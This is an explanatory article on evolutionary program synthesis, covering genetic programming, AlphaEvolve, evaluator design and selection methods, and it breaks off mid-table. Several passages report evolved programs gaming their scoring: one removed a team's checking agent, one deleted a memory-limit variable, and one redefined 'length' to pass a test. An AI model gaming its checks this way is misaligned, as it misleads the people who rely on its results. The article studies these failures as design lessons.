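# Evolving programs from a stated goal

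## What it means to state a goal instead of writing the program

In evolutionary program synthesis, a developer states what the software should achieve as a test that a computer can run. A search procedure then generates many programs, tests each one, and builds new programs from those that did well. The developer doesn't write the final program, and may not know what method it will use until the search ends.

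The field has two main branches. Genetic programming, which took shape in the 1980s, creates new programs by randomly changing earlier ones. In newer systems called evolutionary coding agents, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) proposes the changes. The aim is older than both branches. In 1959, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel wrote that the goal was to "Tell the computer what to do, not how to do it" (quoted in McDermott and O'Reilly, *Genetic Programming*, 2012).

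### The basic loop

A run is one complete search. Each program that appears during a run is a candidate, and the stored candidates form the population. A run has five steps, and the last four repeat until the search meets a stopping rule.

1. Start: the search fills the population with random programs, or the developer supplies a seed program, often a crude one, for the search to improve.
2. Run: the evaluator, which is the developer's test in the form of code, executes each candidate.
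3. Score: the evaluator returns one or more numbers for how well the candidate did. Older texts call the evaluator the fitness function and the score fitness.
4. Select: a rule picks the candidates that will become parents, with a preference for high scores.
5. Vary: the search makes new candidates by mutation, which changes part of one program, or by crossover, which combines parts of two.

Koza and Poli's *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* uses the task of finding a program whose output equals x² + x + 1 for every x between −1 and 1. The developer supplies the variable x, some constants and the four arithmetic operations. Suppose the evaluator tries each candidate at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and adds up the errors. The candidate x + 1 has a total error of 2.5, and x² + 1 has a total error of 3. Most random formulas do worse, so these two have a good chance of becoming parents. If crossover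 then replaces the 1 in the first formula with the whole of the second, the result is x + x² + 1, which has zero error. That swap was one of many made at random, without any algebra, and only its score distinguished it from the others.

Koza and Poli say that a person must specify five things before such a run: the inputs and constants that programs may use, the operations they may use, the evaluator, settings such as population size, and the rule for stopping and picking the result. After that, people usually don't steer the run, except perhaps to stop it. The goal specification is everything the developer supplies to say what is wanted, including test cases, constraints and any description in words. The search determines how the inputs, constants and operations are arranged, and therefore how the program behaves.

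AlphaEvolve divides the work similarly. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) describe two core inputs that the user provides: a seed program, with the parts that may change marked off, and an evaluator. Preparing them can take a lot of work, because people have to build the environment for the model and the search. A practitioner quoted in InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) attributes almost all the published successes of such systems to very good design of these environments.

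### Why leave the behaviour unwritten?

The main reason to state a goal instead of writing the program is that checking a solution is often far easier than constructing one. Alan Turing (1950) gave the small example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Testing a number takes a few seconds. No obvious formula leads to the answer, so the plainest method is to count upwards from 51, which succeeds at 81, on the thirty-first try.

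Warehouse routes pose the same kind of problem on a larger scale. A worker who has to collect goods from 15 shelves can visit them in more than a trillion different orders. Measuring one route only requires adding up sixteen distances, but trying every route is much harder, and with 20 shelves the number of orders passes two quintillion. The company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to search for a better route-planning program, with distance as the measure. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report a 10.4% improvement over a planner that the company had already optimised heavily, which saved staff more than 15,000 km of travel.

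Even here the check is weaker than it is for Turing's puzzle, which is solved once someone finds 81. A total distance shows which of two planners did better on a given set of orders, but not whether an even better planner exists or how either would do on next month's orders.

### When "good" has no number

The argument from easy checking fails when nobody can write the check. One commenter in the InfoQ article observed that most production software is business logic with unclear success criteria. For example, customers should find a refund policy fair, but two sensible people can disagree about which of two versions is better, and neither can write a formula that settles it.

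A person could do the scoring instead, as Turing imagined when he put the "judgment of the experimenter" in the place of natural selection, but the number of candidates makes this hard. When the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its machine-learning models, the search went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. At one minute per candidate, a human judge would need about 100 hours and would have to apply the same standard throughout.

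Many tasks lie in between, because they can be scored with a number only after someone has decided what to value. The retailer Coolblue, for example, wanted better demand forecasts. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote Cas Ruger, one of its data scientists, who describes an evaluator that combined accuracy over the first 7 days with accuracy over the full 28 and added a strict penalty for forecasting too little. The penalty reflects a business decision that running out of stock is worse than holding too much. A different company might have decided otherwise and got a different program. What the developer leaves out of the score also matters, because the search will exploit any property that the evaluator doesn't measure.

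### Other ways to get a program

A programmer who writes code by hand chooses each step and can usually explain why a line is there. This works well when someone already knows the method. For a payroll calculation fully specified by law, an evolutionary search would add work and doubt for no benefit.

Deductive synthesis also starts from a statement of what the program should do, but the statement is in formal logic. A developer might require that a traffic controller eventually give every waiting road a green light, and never give one to two crossing roads at once. A tool then derives a program that provably meets the requirements, which researchers call correct by construction. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) trace this work to a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in the 1950s. Evolved programs have no such guarantee. McDermott and O'Reilly draw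 a similar contrast with inductive programming, a related method that typically handles only programs already known to be correct. Genetic programming works mostly with programs that run but behave imperfectly, and uses tests to measure how far they fall short.

Egolf and colleagues compared deriving programs from logical specifications with asking a language model to write them. They used 433 solvable specifications of controllers. The symbolic tool ltlsynt produced programs for 396 of them; an independent checker confirmed 354 and ran out of time on the other 42. OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, had one attempt at each task. In the better of two output formats, 229 of its programs passed the check and 91 failed, and in the remaining cases the model or the checker hit a limit. The experiment is better evidence about the value of derivation than about the value of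 evolution, because GPT-5 never received a score that it could use to improve its programs.

To get this guarantee, someone has to write the requirements in logic, and the proof covers only what they wrote. Egolf and colleagues had to guard against controllers that satisfied every formula trivially by freezing. A logical specification also classifies programs only as right or wrong, so it can't rank two wrong programs as the score did with x + 1 and x² + 1. Evolutionary selection depends on that ranking.

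Training a neural network is closer to evolution, because the developer also states a goal, usually as a measure of error, and leaves the behaviour open. Training then adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, in small steps that reduce the error. The result is those weights, which nobody can read as a list of instructions. An evolutionary run instead produces code, and Google sells AlphaEvolve partly on this point. Beyer (2026) promises customers human-readable results in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

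The value of readable code depends on what the reader is looking for. *BEAGLE* (Forsyth, 1981) describes a system that evolved short rules for classifying cases. One test used the records of 113 heart patients, 70 of whom had survived. The goal was a payoff table that gave one point for each correct classification and subtracted one for each mistake, with a small deduction for long rules. After 500 generations, the best rule predicted survival if a patient's mean arterial pressure was at least 61 minus the urinary output. It was right for 81% of the patients, against 75% for a standard statistical method. Conventional packages gave coefficients to eight or ten decimal places, but Forsyth remarked that a hospital orderly could apply this rule without a computer.

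The evolved rule got its better total by making only 2 mistakes among the patients who lived. It classed 20 of the 43 patients who died as survivors, while the statistical method did so for 12. Forsyth noted that the table could have weighted the two kinds of error differently, and that in practice the weights would no doubt differ. Anyone could read the rule, but its text alone would not have revealed that it missed so many deaths. Both percentages come from the same patients that the methods had learned from, so neither shows how well the rule would do on new ones.

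### From Turing's remark to a commercial service

The idea of searching by evolution is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, published after his death, mentioned a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as the criterion. His 1950 paper proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, and compared changes to the machine with mutations. Turing expected this to go faster than natural evolution because an experimenter need not rely on random mutations, and one who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help.

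In one of the first experiments, Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, simulated a small computer named Herman on an IBM 704, together with a "teacher" and a "learner", and published the results in January 1958. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* quotes Friedberg's reason for trying. For tasks such as translation, people would have to either work out an exact science of the task or build a machine that could act "without being told precisely how". The machine solved its problems, but Friedberg was "not satisfied by the way it came about". A follow-up paper, *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959), found that grading individual instructions could help the machine learn.

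In the 1960s Lawrence Fogel evolved finite state machines, simple devices that move between a fixed set of states. McDermott and O'Reilly call this probably the first successful genetic programming. Later researchers evolved programs shaped like trees, in which one branch can be replaced with another and the program still runs. Cramer (1985) evolved a multiplication program this way. McDermott and O'Reilly credit Cramer with the first use of trees, although Forsyth had represented rules as binary trees four years earlier. John Koza began experiments in the late 1980s and published a large book on them in 1992. He turned these scattered attempts into a field by showing that one method could solve many different test problems.

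Language models could propose changes better than random ones, as Turing had hoped. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI used a model trained on code to propose mutations, and Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied a similar idea to mathematics in 2023. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that critical parts of Google's infrastructure were already running algorithms the system had found. Google opened a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025 and made the system generally available on July 9, 2026.

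### Author, prediction, responsibility

In *Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Qureshi ask whether computers that "program themselves" are fact or fiction. That phrase leaves out much of the human work. In the heart study, a person chose the payoff table and the operations that a rule could use. But nobody chose the number 61 or the idea of subtracting urinary output from it, so it is hard to say who wrote the rule.

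It is also unclear how well anyone can predict what such a program will do. Turing thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, yet able to predict its behaviour to some extent. We can at least inspect an evolved program, but it is an empirical question whether inspection and testing are enough to predict its behaviour on inputs that the evaluator never tried.

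Someone has to answer for the result. Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering at the software company JetBrains, told Google, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." That arrangement is workable for a firm that wants a faster code editor. But if a hospital had adopted Forsyth's rule and sent home a patient who then died, people could have blamed whoever wrote the payoff table, the maker of the search software, the hospital that approved the rule, or the orderly who applied it correctly.

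## Writing the goal as an evaluator

A developer who starts writing an evaluator has already assumed that the problem suits an evolutionary search. It does only if a computer can score every candidate without help, the developer can afford to run the scoring hundreds or thousands of times, and the score reflects what the developer wants.

### Which problems suit the method

Practical guidance comes from research on computer systems, which usually aims to make a network, a database or a data centre faster or cheaper. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied evolutionary coding agents to 11 such problems, mainly using OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Their advice can be summarised as four questions.

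- Is the change confined to a small part of the system? A scheduler or a load balancer qualifies. A protocol that many machines carry out together doesn't.
- Can a test show which of two candidates is better, and whether both are still correct? This is easy for a load balancer, which only has to send every request to some copy of the same service. It is hard for a program that rewrites database queries, because no general method can decide whether two arbitrary queries always give the same answer.
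- Is the test fast and cheap? If each evaluation takes many hours and costs hundreds of dollars, a whole search can last months or years and cost hundreds of thousands.
- Can an existing solver do the job? Some problems fit a standard mathematical form, such as integer linear programming, and Cheng and colleagues don't expect evolution to do as well on those.

One of the 11 problems involves spot instances, spare computers that cloud companies rent out at 60% to 90% below the usual price but can take back at any moment. Moving to another computer takes time. A program has to decide when to use a spot instance, when to pay full price and when to wait. The evaluator replayed records of past availability in a simulator, rejected any candidate that missed a deadline, and scored the rest by the money they saved. In round 389 of 400, the search found a program that saved 7% more on average than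 the best published method. The run took five hours and cost less than $20. The search used 30% of the records, but Cheng and colleagues measured the final result on all of them, so the 7% partly reflects records that had guided the search.

Language model compression is poorly suited to program evolution because each evaluation must compress the whole model and then measure how well it still predicts text. A 200-round search took about 12 hours and only tuned the settings of the existing method.

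Each of the 11 searches cost $20 or less, not counting the researchers' time. Describing the problem and refining the evaluator typically took them between a few hours and a few days, and several teams could start from a simulator that earlier researchers had published. Different students ran the searches with different settings, so the results can't show how often the method succeeds.

A more systematic follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested three search frameworks and two language models on ten problems, running each combination three times for up to 100 rounds. On the problem of copying data between clouds as cheaply as possible, the best combination had an average cost of 690 in the simulator, compared with 626 for a method designed by people. So even when a problem is suitable, the search may not find a better program than people have already designed.

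### What the evaluator returns

The evaluator is a function h that takes a candidate p and returns one or more scores, h(p) = (s₁, …, sₖ). The search can rank any two candidates by a single score, but if there are several, someone has to decide how much of one score is worth giving up to improve another.

AlphaEvolve users also describe the problem in words, and the language model uses this description when it proposes changes. Selection depends only on h, so a candidate that contradicts the description stays in the population if it scores well. When two candidates get the same score, h does not favour the one the developer would have preferred.

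Developers can build h from several kinds of evidence, and each kind leaves something unstated.

| Form of the goal | What h returns | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Error on examples | The distance between the program's answers and the right ones | Behaviour on other inputs, and which errors do the most harm |
| Passed tests | The share of tests passed | Anything that no test covers, and how badly a failed test failed |
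| Simulated performance | Cost, speed or a similar measure | Whatever the simulator omits, and conditions missing from its data |
| A property to check | A pass, or a case that violates the property | Every other quality, including speed |
| A formal specification | A proof that the program is correct, or a failure | Requirements that nobody wrote in logic, and which correct program is best |
| A model's judgement | A grade or a preference | The standard behind the grade, and whether it will stay the same |

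Most of the systems studies relied on simulated performance, so a scheduler might do well only on the patterns in its test data. In the follow-up, Cheng and colleagues warn that scoring schedulers on a single pattern of availability made them worse on unseen workloads, but the comparison in their appendix gives this warning little support. A search using 3% of the training records and one using all of them produced savings curves with similar shapes and the same ranking of methods. Varied test data is still a sensible precaution, but that experiment doesn't show how much it helps.

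Scores can also be noisy. In one network simulation, data flows started at slightly different random times, so the same program scored differently from run to run. One framework that compared candidates on small samples rejected 89% to 97% of the proposals. Cheng and colleagues recommend testing each candidate several times and using the median score.

### Returning a counterexample

A low score shows that a candidate program failed, but not where. Counterexample-guided synthesis, an alternative long used in formal methods, has a checker test each candidate against a stated property and return a case that violates it. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) combines this method with a language model.

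Their problems were planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order. The model wrote a function that estimates how far any situation is from the goal, and a simple planner then took only steps that lowered the estimate. The function had to ensure that, wherever these steps led, the planner always had another step that lowered the estimate until it reached the goal, so it never got stuck.

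In one puzzle, block 1 sits on block 2, block 3 sits on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. An early function estimated the starting position's distance from the goal as 4. Picking up either block raised the estimate to 5, so every useful move seemed to lead away from the goal. When the checker finds such a position, it stops the evaluation and gives the model the position, its estimate and the estimates for every possible next step. The final function estimated the starting distance as 6, so picking up a block now lowered the estimate.

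Pereira and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that samples 25 separate functions from the model and keeps the one that solves the most training puzzles. They also ran their repair loop without the property, so the model received only which puzzle its function had failed to solve and how much searching the planner had done. The table gives the number of test puzzles solved out of 900. The repair-loop figures are averages over three runs.

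| Method | Planner that only goes downhill | Planner that can backtrack |
|---|---|---|
| Repair loop with the property | 623.3 | not tested |
| Best of 25 by score | 430 | 573 |
| Repair loop with a score only | 412.3 | 572.7 |

The property also reduced the search from 25 candidates per run to an average of 3.4, and evaluation from 206.25 CPU-hours per type of puzzle to 10.75 minutes. The CPU-hours figure comes from the earlier method's original paper.

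The fairest comparison is between 623.3 and roughly 573, because the score-based methods had selected their functions for a planner that can backtrack. The gain is clear, but it does not extend to the block-stacking puzzles, where the best of 25 independent attempts solved all 90 and the property-guided functions solved 77.3. Picking the best of 25 is not an evolutionary search, since no attempt builds on another, so the savings over a full evolutionary system could be smaller.

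The property sets no limit on how long a function may take to compute an estimate, and the failures reflect this omission. In 2,700 test runs, the planner got stuck only once, and it ran out of time in every other failed run. The method also depends on finding a property that matters for the task and that a computer can check quickly, which nobody has for a fair refund policy.

More feedback isn't always better, even when the goal is a score. The follow-up by Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback for the spot-instance scheduler. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the model was given only the total cost, by 13.0% when it was also given the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it was given a full breakdown of every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction with the full breakdown to overfitting. This was one comparison on one problem, so the order may differ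 elsewhere.

### Partial credit

For many goals, a near miss is still a failure, so an all-or-nothing score matches them exactly. But it is a poor guide for a search, because selection has to rank programs that don't work yet, and this score gives them all zero.

The usual remedy is to reward progress. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving a broken program a low score instead of zero, so that the useful parts of its code stay available. In one search, a candidate ran past a 600-second limit, but after an automatic repair step it finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. This result supports repairing failed programs, but the experiment didn't test whether low scores work better than zeros.

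Partial credit adds to the goal the assumption that programs with higher partial scores are closer to a full solution, which can be false. A program that sorts 99 of 100 lists correctly might need one small fix, or it might use an approach that can never sort the last list.

### Penalties and hard constraints

In this invented example, one machine has three jobs waiting at minute 0. Job A takes 1 minute, job B takes 4, and job C takes 7 and must finish by minute 8. The search has produced three schedulers.

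| Scheduler | Order | Finishing times | Average delay | Late jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest job first | A, B, C | 1, 5, 12 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| Shortest first, unless that would break a deadline | A, C, B | 1, 8, 12 | 7 minutes | 0 |
| Earliest deadline first | C, A, B | 7, 8, 12 | 9 minutes | 0 |

If h measures only the average delay, the first scheduler wins, even though job C finishes four minutes late. The developer may have thought it obvious that deadlines matter, but the score doesn't account for them.

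Now let h be the average delay plus 5 for every late job, with lower scores better. The first scheduler gets 11, the second gets 7 and the third gets 9, so the second wins. The size of the penalty also matters. With a penalty of 0.5, the first scheduler gets 6.5 and wins again. The winner changes at a penalty of 1, because the second scheduler's average delay is one minute longer than the first's. The search will accept a late job whenever doing so lowers the average delay by more than the penalty.

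No gain on other measures can make up for breaking a hard constraint. If h rejects every scheduler with a late job, the second scheduler wins regardless of the averages. The spot-instance evaluator treated deadlines this way. But early in a search every candidate may break the rule, which brings back the problem of all-or-nothing scores. To avoid this, a developer can penalize violations during the search and reject them only when choosing the final program.

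Neither version protects job B, which finishes at minute 5 under the first scheduler and at minute 12 under the winning one. If B's owner would object to the delay, the goal is still incomplete.

Penalties can also backfire. One of the systems problems was to improve a team of AI agents that write software together, and the evaluator subtracted credit for each failure in their teamwork, including failures to check the work. When the search could change the team's make-up, it removed the agent that checked the work. The team's success rate on a programming benchmark fell to 30%, compared with 40% for the original team and 53% for the best evolved one.

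Some constraints are better enforced outside the score. When Cheng and colleagues let the language model rewrite whole files, one program deleted the variable that held a memory limit and ran without it. Restricting the model's edits to a marked block of code would have protected the variable.

### Several scores at once

Most real goals have several parts, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. One of the systems problems was to reorder a table before a language model reads it, so that the model can reuse work from one row to the next. A good program runs quickly and achieves a high hit rate, the share of text that the model can reuse.

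*Barbarians at the Gate* gives the score as 0.5 × hit rate + 0.5 × 1/(1 + runtime). If runtime is in seconds, cutting it from one second to almost nothing adds 0.25 to the score, enough to offset a drop of 50 percentage points in hit rate. The follow-up gives the same formula with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so the same cut in runtime offsets a drop of only 2.6 points. Both papers describe the two parts as equally weighted, so a reader who saw only that description would misunderstand what the second search rewarded.

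People often don't know how much weight to give each objective. Cheng and colleagues report that they struggled to weigh even load against speed in a load balancer. They suggest that future systems could show a researcher pairs of programs, ask which is better and infer the weights from the answers. The evaluator can also return the scores separately and leave the trade-off to the selection rule, or to a person who looks at the best candidates at the end.

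### When each test is expensive

Some tests are too slow to run on every candidate. *Janus* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) lists how long it takes to check different kinds of result. Checking a new method for multiplying matrices takes about 0.7 milliseconds, simulating a design for a tiny optical device takes about 10 hours, and testing a charging schedule on a real battery takes about four days. Testing 1,000 schedules one after another would take almost 11 years.

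An evaluator can run quick tests before slow ones. It might first check that a candidate runs at all, then try it on a rough cost model, then in a detailed simulator, and finally on the real system. This saves a great deal of time, but it discards any good candidate that fails a crude early test.

Another answer is to predict the result of the expensive test with a cheap substitute, or proxy. The search can then drift towards candidates that the proxy scores wrongly. Liu and colleagues showed this with a proxy trained on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein. When they used its predictions to guide a search, the predicted scores rose to about 5.6, while the measured fluorescence of the chosen variants fell to about 2.9.

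Janus therefore evolves the proxies along with the programs. A language model writes each proxy as a small program, using its background knowledge of the subject, and Janus adjusts the proxy to match the real results so far. It favours proxies whose top choices include the candidates with the best real results. The real evaluator never changes, and a candidate must pass it to join the population. Janus also sends some candidates straight to the real evaluator, in case all the proxies make the same mistake.

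On five engineering tasks, with three runs of each, Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that used only the real evaluator. Janus came within 1% of that search's final improvement with 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average. The reduction ranged from 16.7% on an optical device to 82.8% on a stock-delivery problem. On the optical device, the full system's final improvement was 656%, compared with 430% when the proxies couldn't evolve. The "real" evaluators were simulators, so Janus has yet to show the same reduction with physical batteries or chips.

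### Letting a model write the evaluator

In Janus, a person still supplies the deciding test, but *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the evaluation. It evolves programs that control robots in long tasks, such as moving objects between positions under the rules of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Success becomes visible only after many correct moves, so a pass-or-fail score gives the search almost no guidance, and useful partial credit is hard to specify by hand.

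MEMENTO first runs a starting program and records what the robot does. A language model then writes a pool of evaluators, all of which score the same recordings. A language model judges the evaluators several separate times, the best is chosen by majority vote, and the model writes variations on it for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the system freezes the evaluator and starts evolving the robot programs. From then on it records how often the robot really succeeds, but the search doesn't use that figure.

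The extra stage was necessary in these experiments because searches with unevolved evaluators solved neither type of task. But it has a weakness that Janus avoids. The judges choose an evaluator by watching recordings of a weak early program, so they can't see how a much stronger program might exploit that evaluator, and no later measurement corrects their choice. A developer who uses this method should watch the real success rate and be suspicious if it stops rising while the score keeps rising.

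### What eleven mathematicians did with a goal

Most of this evidence comes from people who build such systems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 11 outside mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months on research problems they chose. All were faculty or senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe, and some rarely wrote code.

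Each participant began with a 45-minute introduction and could then run as many experiments as they liked. They shared a channel with the system's designers and with mathematicians on the development team. After three or four weeks, the researchers interviewed them. Two researchers independently looked for patterns in the interviews and messages, and checked these patterns against the logs of more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 per person.

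Participants could describe a problem in a sentence or two. An assistant then drafted a fuller problem statement, a seed program and an evaluator, and a second AI agent checked the draft for known loopholes. Participants could try the setup on a small scale before starting a search that might run for days. One participant spent little time on the first description because correcting the assistant's guess seemed easier.

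A typical participant started several short runs on a problem, changing the set-up after each, before letting one run for days. Bäuerle and colleagues use the term "intentmaking" for this process, in which people discover what they want to ask for by seeing what the system does with their first attempts.

In one exchange, a participant wanted to cut all the edges of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (the equivalent of planes in a space with more dimensions) as possible. The search soon found an easy solution and then stalled. A team member explained that the score was too sparse because it didn't show whether new attempts were getting closer.

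The participant, a mathematician, asked whether a score of 5.1 could mean six hyperplanes that were nearly five. The team member knew the search needed partial credit, and suggested giving it to five hyperplanes that covered almost everything. The participant saw a natural way to do that, by counting the edges cut, but warned that partial credit might mislead because in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". They settled on a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions and still prefer complete ones.

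Participants also found programs that scored well without solving the problem. One program got past the evaluator by defining its own kind of list, in which "length" had a new meaning. Another participant said that it took "a lot of effort to close the loopholes". The automatic check caught common tricks before a run began, but new ones still appeared during the search.

The study is limited because Google DeepMind built the system, helped the participants and wrote the report, and because there was no comparison group. The participants also had no strict limits on computing, whereas people who pay for each run may plan more and experiment less. Still, several participants published papers based on their results, so the revisions weren't just beginners struggling with a new tool.

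### Does the developer only state the goal?

The claim holds up in one sense. The mathematicians didn't write the programs that solved their problems, and one said they would never have got anywhere if they'd had to write the code themselves.

The word "only" is harder to defend, because participants had to state the goal, look at the results, and restate it, often dozens of times. They also had to judge whether a rising score meant mathematical progress, which no evaluator could do for them.

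People also supplied some of the method. The kissing number problem, for example, is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Experts at Google DeepMind had found that AlphaEvolve did better on it when asked to evolve a time-limited search for good arrangements than when asked for an arrangement directly. The assistant passed such advice on to the participants.

When the search for a better load balancer stalled after 12 rounds, Cheng and colleagues also added a hint, about allocating copies in proportion to demand, and the score rose by 28%. The seed program matters too. For the spot-instance scheduler, starting from a simple program led to better results than starting from the best published method, because the stronger program narrowed the search.

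The goal was not always one person's work. The mathematician chose the problem, but a language model might have written the evaluator, engineers might have built in advice, and a colleague might have suggested a penalty. Some participants approved evaluators they couldn't have written, and one didn't realise until late in the study that they could edit the code by hand.

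## Searching with random changes to programs

An evaluator only judges programs, so a search also needs a way to produce new ones. Classical genetic programming produces them without using any knowledge of how to program. It cuts existing programs at random points, swaps or regrows the pieces, and relies on selection to keep the changes that help.

### Programs as trees

Swapping random pieces of ordinary source code almost never gives a program that runs. Koza and Poli avoid this by storing each program as a tree. The branching points hold functions, such as addition, and the leaves hold terminals, which are inputs or constants. In x + 1, + is at the top and x and 1 are the leaves below it. The computer evaluates the tree from the leaves upwards. Every branch is a complete small program, so any branch can replace any other.

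For this to work, each function must accept every value that another function or a terminal can produce. Koza (1997), in *Genetic Programming*, calls this property closure. Division lacks it because dividing by zero fails. The usual remedy is protected division, which returns a fixed value when the divisor is zero. Koza and Poli use 1, while Koza's earlier article gives 0 as an example. Under Koza and Poli's rule, x ÷ x equals 1 everywhere, but in ordinary code it fails at x = 0, so anyone who copies an evolved formula into other software has to copy the protection too.

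A run starts with random trees. The generator picks a function for the top of each tree and then fills each branch by one of two methods. The "full" method picks only functions until it reaches a set depth, and then only terminals. If every function takes two arguments and the limit is two levels below the top, a full tree has seven nodes. The "grow" method can pick a terminal at any point, which ends that branch early, so its trees vary in size and shape.

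Three operations then fill each new generation:

- Crossover picks a random node in each of two parents and swaps the branches that start there.
- Mutation picks a random node in one parent, deletes the branch that starts there and grows a new random one.
- Reproduction copies a program unchanged.

Koza and Poli give typical rates of about 90% for crossover, 8% for reproduction and 1% for mutation, with perhaps 1% left for operations that change a program's overall structure, such as adding a subroutine. Crossover is often set to pick a function rather than a leaf 90% of the time, because more than half the nodes in a tree of two-argument functions are leaves, and swapping two leaves changes little. Mutation is rare partly for a historical reason. According to McDermott and O'Reilly, Koza kept it rare to distinguish the method clearly from random search. Some of the best later results came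 from systems that use only mutation.

The cycle repeats until a program is good enough or the run reaches its generation limit. Selection can lose the best program, so an implementation should store the best one found so far and return it at the end.

### A run small enough to check by hand

The earlier example with the target x² + x + 1 comes from a complete run that Koza and Poli work through. They make these choices for the five things a developer must specify.

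| Step | Choice in this run |
|---|---|
| Terminals | x, and constants between about −5 and 5 |
| Functions | Addition, subtraction, multiplication and protected division |
| Evaluator | The area between the program's curve and the target curve from x = −1 to x = 1, with lower values better |
| Settings | Four programs; in each generation, crossover makes two, mutation one and reproduction one |
| Stopping rule | Stop when an error falls below 0.01, and return the best program so far |

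The computer builds four random programs and measures their errors, which are now areas instead of sums over five points.

| Program | Equivalent to | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 0.67 |
| (x × x) + 1 | x² + 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 1.70 |
| x × (−1 − (−2)) | x | 2.67 |

Koza and Poli print 1.67 for the constant 2, but the correct value is about 1.70, which doesn't change the ranking. The constant lies above the target curve until x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, and below it after that. The areas between the constant and the curve on either side of that point are about 1.515 and 0.182, and their exact sum is (5√5 − 1)/6.

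Reproduction copies x + 1 into the next generation. Mutation replaces the 2 in 2 + 0 with a new random branch, x ÷ x, so the program now always returns 1 and its error falls to 1.00. Crossover swaps the branch x + 1 in (x + 1) − 0 with the left-hand x in (x × x) + 1. One child is x − 0, which is no improvement. The other is ((x + 1) × x) + 1, which equals x² + x + 1 and has an error of zero, so the run stops after one generation.

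Once selection had picked these two parents, success was fairly likely. Each parent has five nodes, so there are 25 possible pairs of cutting points, and seven of those pairs produce the exact answer.

Real runs rarely go like this. In this example, the answer needs only seven nodes, and the random start happened to include two programs that were each missing only one term. Koza and Poli say that real populations contain thousands or millions of programs. On harder problems, most runs fail even after creating 300,000 programs.

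### Other ways to represent a program

Closure is easy to achieve when every value is a number. But most software also handles text, lists and true-or-false values, and many functions work on only some of these. Researchers have developed several representations that keep programs valid after random changes.

- Typed trees specify what kind of value each branch must return. A robot's "turn" function might need an angle on one branch and a follow-up command on the other, and crossover swaps only branches of matching types.
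- Grammars are rules for writing valid programs, and the search builds programs only by following them. In grammatical evolution, the search changes a list of integers that determines which rules to apply.
- Push is a programming language designed for evolution. It keeps a separate stack, or pile of values, for each type. The instruction for adding integers takes two from the integer stack and puts back their sum, and does nothing if there are fewer than two. Random sequences of instructions therefore still run.
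- Linear programs are lists of simple instructions that read and write a set of memory registers.
- Graphs let several parts of a program use the same intermediate result. In Cartesian genetic programming, three integers can define a node by giving its two inputs and its function. If x is item 0, y is item 1 and multiplication is function 2, then "0 1 2" means x × y, and later nodes can reuse the product.

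Programs can also contain subroutines that evolve along with the main program. Koza reports that, on all but the simplest problems, such subroutines usually make solutions smaller and reduce the number of evaluations needed. The bug-repair system GenProg uses existing software as its seed program.

### Choosing the parents

Selection has to favour good programs without always picking the best one, or the population soon fills with near-copies of it. In fitness-proportionate selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the population's total fitness: pᵢ = fᵢ / (f₁ + … + fₙ). Better programs must have higher fitness but have lower error, so error has to be converted to fitness first, for example with f = 1/(1 + error).

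Tournament selection picks t programs at random and takes the best of them. In a population of P programs with no ties, the program ranked i wins with probability ((P − i + 1)ᵗ − (P − i)ᵗ) / Pᵗ. The table applies both rules to the four starting programs.

| Program | Error | Fitness-proportionate | Tournament of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 0.67 | 34% | 44% |
| x² + 1 | 1.00 | 29% | 31% |
| 2 | 1.70 | 21% | 19% |
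| x | 2.67 | 16% | 6% |

Fitness-proportionate selection weakens as a population improves. If all the errors lie between 0.10 and 0.12, the fitness values lie between 0.89 and 0.91, and the choice of parents is almost random. Tournaments depend only on rank, so they don't have this problem.

Both rules combine the results of all the tests into one number, which can hide a program that does part of the task perfectly. Lexicase selection uses the separate results. To choose one parent, it does the following:

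1. Put the tests in a random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first test.
3. Repeat with the next test, using only the programs that remain, until one program is left. If the tests run out, pick one of the remaining programs at random.

For example, suppose the task is to return the middle letter of a word, or the middle two if the word has an even number of letters. A program's error is the number of single-letter edits needed to correct its answer, or 10 if it gives no answer. The population contains four programs.

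| What the program returns | cat (a) | horse (r) | bird (ir) | monkey (nk) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
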